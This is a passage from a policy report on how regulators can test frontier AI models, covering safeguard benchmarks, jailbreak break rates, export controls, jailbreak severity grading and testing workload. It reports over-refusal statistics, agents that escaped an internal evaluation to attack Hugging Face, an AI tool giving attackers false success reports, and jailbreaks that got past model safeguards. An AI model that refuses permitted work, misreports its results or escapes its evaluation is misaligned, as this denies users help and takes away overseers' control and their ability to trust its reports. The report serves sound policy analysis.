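A capability test measures what a model can do, ideally with its safeguards off, while a safeguard test measures how often someone can get harmful help from the model with its safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes benchmarks from red-teaming, which focuses more on how well existing safeguards withstand an adversary.

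The table uses invented numbers for four models. Each cell shows the chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer, which is the chance that it gets past the safeguards multiplied by the chance that the model can answer it.

| | Strong safeguards (2% of harmful requests get through) | Weak safeguards (90% get through) |
|---|---|---|
| More capable model (can answer 80%) | 1.6% | 72% |
| Less capable model (can answer 40%) | 0.8% | 36% |

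A rule for models with a capability score above 60% covers both models in the top row, including the one that helps an attacker 1.6% of the time, but misses the model that helps 36% of the time. The example treats every useful answer as equally harmful. This could understate the risk from the more capable model, because some of the extra questions it can answer may be the most dangerous ones.

### How safeguard benchmarks work

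*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Experts wrote more than 1,000 prompts about CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. According to Scale AI's *Fortress* page, each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains information that someone could act on, and three AI models answer them by majority vote. If they answer yes to two questions out of five, the response scores 40%. The model's risk score is the average over all the prompts, so lower is better.

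A model that refused everything would get a perfect risk score, so the experts also wrote a harmless prompt to match each harmful one. For example, a harmful prompt might be a request for a plan to repeat a crime, and the matching harmless prompt might be a request for a historical account of that crime. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
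|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4% | 0.5% |

These are older models, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard is now 8.2%. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.5% with extended reasoning off, worse than the much less capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A low average can hide a serious weakness. A risk score of 8% could mean that a model answered 8% of the prompts completely, or that it gave away a little in every response. The overall score also combines results from prompts about weapons and financial crime. Each FORTRESS prompt is a single message, while a real user can keep talking. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal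 rates may not show how models behave in real situations.

A model that refuses more requests may not refuse more of the hazardous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 combinations of models and software refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks that concealed a hazard. The combination that refused 74% of the routine tasks therefore refused a smaller share of the hazardous ones. LatchBio sells software to biologists, who want fewer refusals, but these numbers are consistent with its complaint about refusals.

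### What a low break rate does not prove

Gray Swan's tracker reports how often an attack gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, which the company calls a break. The company has tested 54 models, using both single messages and longer conversations. The table shows its results for three models from November 2026. The last column gives the calculated chance of at least one biological break in 50 attempts, assuming each attempt is independent.

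| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts are not independent, partly because a company that monitors its accounts may ban an attacker long before the fiftieth try. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A break rate for one attempt is therefore useful for comparing models but doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

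The rate also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models, and it reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model at all, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. The overall rate therefore understates what the most skilled participants can do. However, a break doesn't prove that the model's answer would have worked.

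In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

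That zero applies only to FAR.AI's search, which used a basic set of attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's results are still informative, because a model that anyone can break for $58 is much easier to misuse than one that takes specialists and a larger budget to break. But FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses, an attacker can try the next. A regulator can't judge how much one company's safeguards reduce the danger without knowing what the less protected models can do.

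Safeguard scores can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards. A legal classification based on such a score could be wrong within a week, even if nobody had retrained the model.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls

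On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both would get the same score on a capability test run with the safeguards off.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

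Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public explanation. The company says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, attackers could already get the same help from other models without the jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to make this argument, but other researchers could check it by running the same tests.

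The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

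Anthropic didn't report any change to the underlying model during those weeks. A capability benchmark would have given the same result on 9 June, 12 June and 30 June, so the government could not have used it to decide when to impose or lift the controls. Those decisions seem to have depended on how well the safeguards worked and how much the government trusted Anthropic to maintain them.

### Grading a failed safeguard

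The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four factors determine the rating:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
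- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The first factor matters most because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is rated zero, regardless of the other three. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have received a high rating, but it would get zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's finding would probably also get zero.

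In November the Frontier Model Forum published its own version, which rates four similar factors from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools helps companies avoid overreacting to trivial failures. But one company's weak safeguards can then make another company's failure look less serious. If several models have the same dangerous capability and weak safeguards, each new jailbreak would get a low rating even though attackers had plenty of help.

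### Misuse that has already happened

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, which the attackers had split into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its results.

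Amazon described a less sophisticated campaign in February 2026. A Russian-speaking group with limited technical skills used commercial AI services to help it break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The group exploited weak passwords rather than new flaws, and moved on when it met better defences. AI Frontiers also mentions that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive cyber operations.

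Even a fairly small model can be useful to an attacker. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that got some of its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that was far behind the frontier by then.

A threshold designed to identify the most capable hacking models would probably have missed these cases. No model completed AISI's first simulated company network until April 2026, months after the attacks Anthropic described. Anthropic's safety policy at the time had no formal capability threshold for cyber operations. Amazon didn't name the AI services used in its case, but guessing weak passwords doesn't require an exceptional model. A threshold low enough to catch all three cases would also cover most general-purpose models that people use for ordinary programming.

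These campaigns might have happened without AI, though probably on a smaller scale. Each firewall attack was easy, and the harm came from how many there were. A benchmark that measures the hardest task a model can complete won't capture that kind of risk.

The public record of misuse is also incomplete. Companies can see misuse only on their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. They are probably more likely to catch careless attackers than skilled ones, so the known cases don't show that the most capable models are safe from misuse.

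### Does capability set the worst case?

People who favour capability tests can reply that no jailbreak can make a model do something it is unable to do. If the safeguards on every model in the invented table above failed completely, the capable model with strong safeguards would go from helping an attacker 1.6% of the time to 80%. It would then be more dangerous than the less capable model with weak safeguards, which would rise only from 36% to 40%.

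Safeguards could fail suddenly. Anthropic said in June that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. A thief who stole a model's weights could also run it without the company's filters or monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's framework reflects the same reasoning by limiting a jailbreak's overall rating according to how much capability the jailbreak adds. Regulators therefore have a good reason to keep measuring capability even when safeguards appear to be working.

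A capability score is an upper limit only for one model working alone, and only if testers have drawn out its best performance. An attacker who combines models may achieve more than any one of them could alone. The worst case for a single task also doesn't account for an attacker who repeats an easy task thousands of times.

A rule that considers only the worst case would treat a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none, which would give companies little reason to improve them. Regulators could instead use capability scores to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, and safeguard tests to check whether they are strong enough. However, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models become more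 capable.

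## Can regulators test every frontier system as their number grows?

Regulators could probably run automated tests on every frontier system, but they don't appear to have enough experts to examine each one closely. One forecast is that more than 200 models will exceed California's compute threshold by 2030. A rule that covers only the most advanced models keeps the workload small, but each year it misses more models that would once have counted as dangerous.

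### How many models are there?

The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation was used to train each model. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and (more speculatively) Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. For eight of the 33, Epoch AI gave no figure and judged only that the model was probably above 10^25. When developers disclosed too little, it often estimated computation from benchmark scores, so even a count based on computation partly depends on benchmarks.

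Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends past trends in spending, hardware and the number of releases to forecast how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its central forecast is 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms.

This forecast is hard to check. The count could have risen from two models by mid-2025 to 10 by 2026 only if several very large ones came out in the second half of 2025. There seems to be no reliable public count since then, and developers publish fewer details about training than they used to. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's lower threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had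 urged the European Commission to update that threshold, but it had not committed to a change.

The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 models above an older threshold of 10^23 operations and another 86 that might qualify. About a year later, Epoch AI counted at least 324, almost double the earlier total even if all 86 uncertain models are included.

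The forecasts probably understate a regulator's workload, because they count only notable models and only new training runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator might want to test both, because further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Outsiders can't always tell what counts as one model. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AIAL could not tell whether Sol was a version of Luna or a separate model.

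The number of models above a fixed test score may grow even faster than the number above a fixed amount of compute, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that this efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 in 2027, which many more companies can afford.

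### Fixed and moving thresholds

An absolute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, while a relative threshold moves with the leading models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both kinds. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release.

The table uses invented scores for five new models a year. The absolute rule covers any model that scores at least 60, the score at which experts think serious danger begins. The relative rule covers any model within 10 points of that year's best.

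| Year | Scores of new models | Covered by the absolute rule | Covered by the relative rule | Dangerous models the relative rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65, 58, 50, 44, 40 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 75, 67, 61, 54, 48 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 85, 78, 70, 63, 55 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 95, 86, 79, 72, 64 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

By the fourth year, the absolute rule covers every new model, including one that scores 64. Testing that model closely may achieve little, because models at that level have been available for three years. The relative rule keeps the workload at two models a year, but it leaves out a model that scores 79, well above the 65 that justified special duties in the first year. It also covers a harmless model in the first year, only because that model was close to the leader.

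Relative thresholds don't guarantee a small number, either. Epoch AI counts how many models each year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three. Its central forecast for 2030 is 11, but the number could be 56 if many companies can afford to compete. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year, so a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below this threshold after about 18 months.

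Regulators can also raise an absolute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI expects more than 100 models above 10^27 operations by 2030, so raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would roughly halve the number of models covered. This is reasonable if defences have improved enough to make models at the old level less dangerous. A regulator that raises the threshold only because it is short of staff should acknowledge that it is accepting more risk.

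### Seven weeks at the top

Under a relative rule, regulators also have to track which models are leading. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and about June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and Epoch AI says that no later model has led for much more than three months.

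A model that is state of the art when testing starts may well be overtaken before testing ends. If the leading model changes at random times, at the average rate since February 2024, the chance of at least one change during the 30-day access window in Executive Order 14409 is about 45%. The chance is higher for slower methods. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, longer than the median time a model held the lead.

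A new leader isn't necessarily more dangerous than the old one, though. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty in a single score can be larger, as with OpenAI's o3, whose 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5. Some changes of leader may therefore reflect only measurement error. A regulator could cover every model within several points of the best, which would make the group larger but more stable.

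### How much work would testing take?

A rough estimate for 2027 needs five assumptions:

- 50 new models, which is the difference between Epoch AI's central forecasts for 2027 and 2028
- three versions of each model that need their own tests, such as one with reduced safeguards, the released product and a major update
- the five threat domains
- half a staff day to run and check an automated test, and 20 days for experts to examine one version in one domain
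- 220 working days per person per year

Only the number of models comes from a published forecast. The values for versions and staff time are guesses, but they show which choices matter most. Testing every version in every domain would require 750 evaluations a year.

| Plan | Staff days per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on everything | 375 | 2 |
| Expert testing of everything | 15,000 | 68 |
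| Automated tests on everything, then expert testing of the most worrying fifth | 3,375 | 15 |
| Expert testing of the 10 leading models only | 3,000 | 14 |
| Expert testing of the 10 leading models, cyber only | 600 | 3 |

The US scheme most resembles the last plan, since it covers only cyber threats and reportedly only state-of-the-art models. That makes it feasible, but most of the reduction in testing comes from leaving out the other four domains and the other 40 models.

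Deadlines make staffing harder than the annual totals suggest. If two of a model's three versions are ready before release, examining both in all five domains takes 200 expert days. A 30-day window has about 21 working days, so the regulator needs about 10 people for that model alone. If three companies submit models in the same month, it needs about 29. It also needs different specialists, because an expert in hacking can't examine a model's advice on radioactive materials.

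None of these plans includes a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues ran one that took up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time, or 3,000 eight-hour days. A single trial in one domain could therefore take as many days of participants' time as experts would need to examine the 10 leading models in all five domains.

Automated tests cost much less to run. At AISI's typical cost of $168 per run, testing a model 12 times on the Zero Energy network costs about $2,000. Doing this for three versions of each of 50 models would cost about $300,000 a year. However, automated tests can be slow. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch and can work for weeks at a time.

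### What testing bodies can handle

CAISI, the US testing centre, would struggle to have experts test every frontier system. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, and the centre spent nothing on computers or anything else, its budget would pay for 40 people, fewer than the 68 needed for experts to test every system.

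A bill in Congress would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Money may not be enough, because the government also has trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the experts who can do this work could easily earn more at private companies.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. That total doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was or whether several covered the same model, but it is far below 750 a year. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give the centre access to more models and also add to its workload.

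The centre also helps federal agencies test the AI tools they buy, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Open-weight models need extra preparation because the centre has to find computers to run them on. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a search for companies that could set up newly released models quickly.

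The UK's AISI has had a much larger budget, about £66 million a year in 2025, and had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. Some of that budget pays for research and for building tests like Zero Energy, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean more models tested.

The National Security Agency has the widest ambitions. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). But the agency could use that access for its own work as well as to test models for danger, and Kosiba did not say that any company had handed over an unreleased model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the administration had not said when testing would begin. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing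 the agency has taken on.

The US framework's reported exemptions for open-weight models, foreign developers and, according to Semafor, lower-cost AI software considerably reduce the amount of testing required. The Daily Signal reported in August that officials were considering adding open-weight models. Anyone can modify these models, so the number of possible versions would be much harder to limit.

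Leaving out foreign developers makes little difference if the aim is to test the most capable models. Epoch AI finds that a US company has made every leading model on its index since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. But the gap has been as short as four months, so a foreign model could reach a capability level that triggered a US review earlier the same year and not be reviewed itself. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), officials have considered other measures for Chinese models, such as trade restrictions and an official warning against using the models. These measures could limit a model's use in the US, but they would not show how dangerous it was.

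### Do benchmarks scale better than anything else?

People who favour benchmarks can argue that no other method can handle a growing number of models. Most of a benchmark's cost comes before anyone uses it. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, which is about $6,700 per model if it is used to test 30 models and $670 if it is used to test 300. Experts who examine models by hand must repeat much of the work for each one, so their costs rise almost in proportion to the number of models.

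This argument is correct about the number of models, but it leaves out how quickly they improve. For example, models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI expected. Regulators have to keep paying for new tests even if only a few companies release models. If the best models keep improving quickly, replacing tests could cost more than running them.

Sharing the tests would spread that cost. CAISI already works with evaluators from other agencies, and NIST has started a program for comparing models. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, says the program's first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so only the genomics work is close to one of the five threats. Governments could also accept each other's results, or those of an independent tester, instead of repeating every evaluation.

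Regulators can reuse only results they can see. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the government about reports that officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Keeping the test questions secret protects the test, but other regulators have to repeat the work if they can't see the results.

Automated tests are probably the only practical way to check every model and every important update. How much expert time they save, if any, depends on how many models they flag. The plan that sends one-fifth of cases to experts needs 15 people. If the tests flagged four-fifths, it would need 56, almost as many as if experts examined every case. Written biology tests may already be close to flagging that many, since the leading models outscore human experts on most of them. In cyber, the hardest tests still separate the best models from the rest, so regulators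 could use them to decide which models experts should examine first.

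## What can regulators use together with benchmarks, or instead of them?

Regulators can use benchmarks as a cheap first check and use other tools for what a score can't show. The most useful additions are expert examination, duties for developers and controls on dangerous materials. None of these works well for open-weight models that people modify privately.

### The case for benchmarks

Supporters of benchmarks point out that they are cheap, other testers can repeat them, and they put different models on the same scale. Gray Swan, for example, has run the same private tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models. Two teams of experts, by contrast, would probably examine the same model differently.

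Benchmarks also measure ability more directly than training compute does. Gupta and Reddie, who develop this argument furthest, want the US to use "weaponization" benchmarks instead of compute as its main measure of danger. These would test whether a system can perform specific high-risk tasks. Each benchmark would specify the data, the scoring, the conditions of use and the hardware. Hardware matters because export controls on the most advanced chips achieve little if a dangerous system runs on ordinary ones. If tests showed that a system could find software flaws automatically on a group of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its controls immediately.

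Gupta and Reddie also think tests would make policy more stable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of chips and model weights, largely based on compute. Within four months a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration authorized sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved customers in China. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government could reverse its policy so easily because it had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. With test results, officials would at least have to explain why a measured danger no longer mattered, although they could still ignore the results.

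Gupta and Reddie's proposal avoids some problems with existing benchmarks. They criticize WMDP for testing knowledge rather than skill, and they want evaluators to keep updating the tests. Developers would bring their models to a secure government computing facility, and the federal testing centre would design the tests. But in chemistry the scoring would rely partly on computer predictions, which don't show whether anyone could make or use the result. Gupta and Reddie also concede that central testing could become a bottleneck and that developers could optimize for the tests.

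Benchmarks are easiest to justify when regulators use them only to choose which models experts should examine, because the scores then don't have to prove that a model is dangerous.

### What a cheap test can and cannot do

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator has 100 models to assess, and 10 of them are dangerous. A cheap test catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the harmless ones. Experts then examine every model the test flagged.

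| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 90 |
| Cleared by the cheap test | 1 | 72 |
| Flagged by the cheap test | 9 | 18 |
| Flagged, then cleared by experts | 1 | 16 |
| Flagged, then confirmed by experts | 8 | 2 |

The cheap test narrows the search for dangerous models. One in three of the 27 models it flags is dangerous, compared with one in ten of all the models and one in 73 of those it clears. But a rule that imposed strict duties on all 27 would burden 18 harmless models.

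The experts reduce that number to two. If each examination takes 20 staff days, they need 540 days instead of the 2,000 it would take to examine every model.

However, the experts can't catch the dangerous model that the cheap test cleared, because they never see it. They also wrongly clear one of the nine that reach them, so two dangerous models now go unregulated instead of one. A second stage like this removes false alarms, but it can't reduce the number of dangerous models missed and may increase it.

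A regulator who wants to miss fewer dangerous models has to examine more harmless ones. With a lower cut-off, the test might flag all 10 dangerous models but clear only half of the 90 harmless ones, leaving the experts 55 models to examine. Another option is to run a second cheap test on all 100 models and examine any model that fails either one. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent, the chance of missing a particular dangerous model falls from 10% to 1%, but the number of harmless models flagged rises from 18 to about 32. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, however. For example, two biology exams would both miss a model whose only dangerous skill was radiological.

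Experts could also examine a random sample of the cleared models. If they picked 10 of the 73, they would have only a 14% chance of including the dangerous one. But over several years, these checks would show roughly how often the screening test misses dangerous models, which regulators need to know because the 90% in this example is an assumption. They could use positive controls to measure the real figure for cyber, but biology has no such controls.

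### How the alternatives compare

The cost ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Tool | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | The computation used to build a model | Low | Misses small models that perform well |
| Developer-based threshold | A company's revenue or research spending | Low | Misses small developers and people who alter downloaded models |
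| Human uplift trial | How much better people do with a model | Very high | Takes months, and participants may not resemble attackers |
| Expert probing | What specialists can get a model to do | High | Depends on the experts' skill and time |
| Probabilistic risk model | The estimated likelihood and scale of harm | Moderate | Makes guesses look precise |
| Safety case | How well evidence supports a developer's claim that a model is safe enough | Moderate to high | The developer chooses the argument |
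| Outside audit | Whether a developer's claims and practices hold up | High | Auditors may lack access or independence |
| Incident reporting | Harm and near misses that have already happened | Low | Comes too late to prevent the first disaster |

### Compute and the size of the developer

A threshold on training compute can apply before a model exists, which no test score can do. But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Models like this also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a threshold on training compute does not measure that improvement.

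Regulators would also have to decide which operations count toward a threshold. A company might use 8 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 1.5 × 10^25 on a failed stage that it has to repeat, and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the failed stage and the data generation both count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

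Even so, in July 2025 they thought nobody had found a better trigger based on a property of the model. They doubted that a law could refer to dangerous properties directly, because those properties were poorly understood and would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Poor understanding is now less of a problem for cyber, where tests have since shown much more clearly what models can do. Timing is still a problem, because testing a finished model can't prevent an accident during training.

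Their alternative is to regulate large developers. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. In 2025 they counted five to ten US companies at the frontier. The regulator's list would grow much more slowly than the number of models, because a company that releases 15 models would appear on it only once. The duties could also cover a company's whole operation, including how it protects research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal evaluation, and such a rule could have required a more secure test environment in advance.

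California already combines compute with revenue, and Anthropic has proposed something similar for the whole country. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, so on this description a chemical or radiological weapon would not be enough.

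A university laboratory could train a specialized biological model for far less than $1 billion, so rules for large developers would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal. A developer's size also doesn't show which of its models needs the most protection. Regulators could sensibly combine the two approaches by using developer size to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what happens to each model.

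### Trials with people and examination by experts

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they are slow. Developers had released newer models before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, so regulators can't wait for a trial of each model.

Regulators could run occasional trials to check what a benchmark score means. If a trial included one model that scored 40% on a virology benchmark and another that scored 60%, it would show whether the extra 20 points gave people any more practical help. Later models would then need only the benchmark, which is cheaper, at least until their scores went well beyond the range in the trial.

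Expert probing suits the second stage of screening better. Specialists can follow up a surprising answer and try a different approach when the first one fails, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. The results are harder to repeat, and the shortage of specialists limits how many models they can examine.

### Estimating the risk itself

A probabilistic risk model estimates how much harm an AI model would cause. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend using a Bayesian network, which links events so that the probability of each one depends on those before it. Users can revise the estimates as new evidence arrives. The researchers also found that companies' cyber thresholds typically weren't tied to specific threats and that governments' thresholds were vague.

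They apply the idea to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. They break the threat into measurable variables, estimate the probabilities using benchmarks, red-teaming and other evidence, and combine these into a risk estimate. The simplified example below uses the same approach with invented numbers.

1. **Define the harm.** Criminals send phishing messages to a company's staff, steal a password and cause a serious loss.
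2. **Estimate the model's effect.** Without a model, 30% of phishing campaigns are convincing. With one, 60% are.
3. **Estimate what follows.** A convincing campaign obtains a password 10% of the time and an unconvincing one 2% of the time. A stolen password leads to a serious loss 20% of the time.
4. **Combine the estimates.** Without a model, the chance of a serious loss per campaign is (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02) × 0.2, or 0.88%. With a model, it is (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02) × 0.2, or 1.36%.
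5. **Include the number of attacks.** Criminals run 1,000 campaigns a year without the model and cause about 9 serious losses. The model saves them so much work that they run 3,000, which cause about 41.
6. **Compare the result with a limit, and update it.** If a newer model makes 80% of campaigns convincing, the estimate rises to about 50 losses. If companies also improve their login security so that stolen passwords are half as useful, it falls to about 25.

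A benchmark of persuasive writing would detect only the change in step 2. If the number of campaigns stayed at 1,000, that change would raise the number of losses from 9 to about 14. Most of the extra harm comes from the larger number of attacks, which depends on what criminals do with the model. In this example, better login security could also prevent more losses than returning to the older model would.

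The main danger is that the estimate looks more precise than it is. If criminals ran anywhere from 2,000 to 6,000 campaigns with the original model, the estimate in step 5 would range from 27 to 82 losses. A legal limit of 50 would fall inside that range. Still, the regulator would know which guess mattered most and could pay for research into it.

Attackers' methods also change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported the attacks on about 30 organizations, in which AI carried out most of the tasks. A risk model based on the assumption that people would direct every stage of an attack would soon have been out of date.

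This approach works best for cyber threats because there have been enough cyberattacks to check the estimates against. Biological, radiological and nuclear attacks have been so rare that many of the probabilities would be little more than opinions. Koessler and colleagues had the same concern when they advised companies against relying mainly on risk estimates.

### Safety cases and outside audits

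A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and railways already use them. An AI developer might claim that releasing a model would not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack, and support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary ability or that its safeguards work. A low benchmark score could support the first argument but would be irrelevant to the second. Safety cases improve on a single threshold because the developer has to explain why the score matters.

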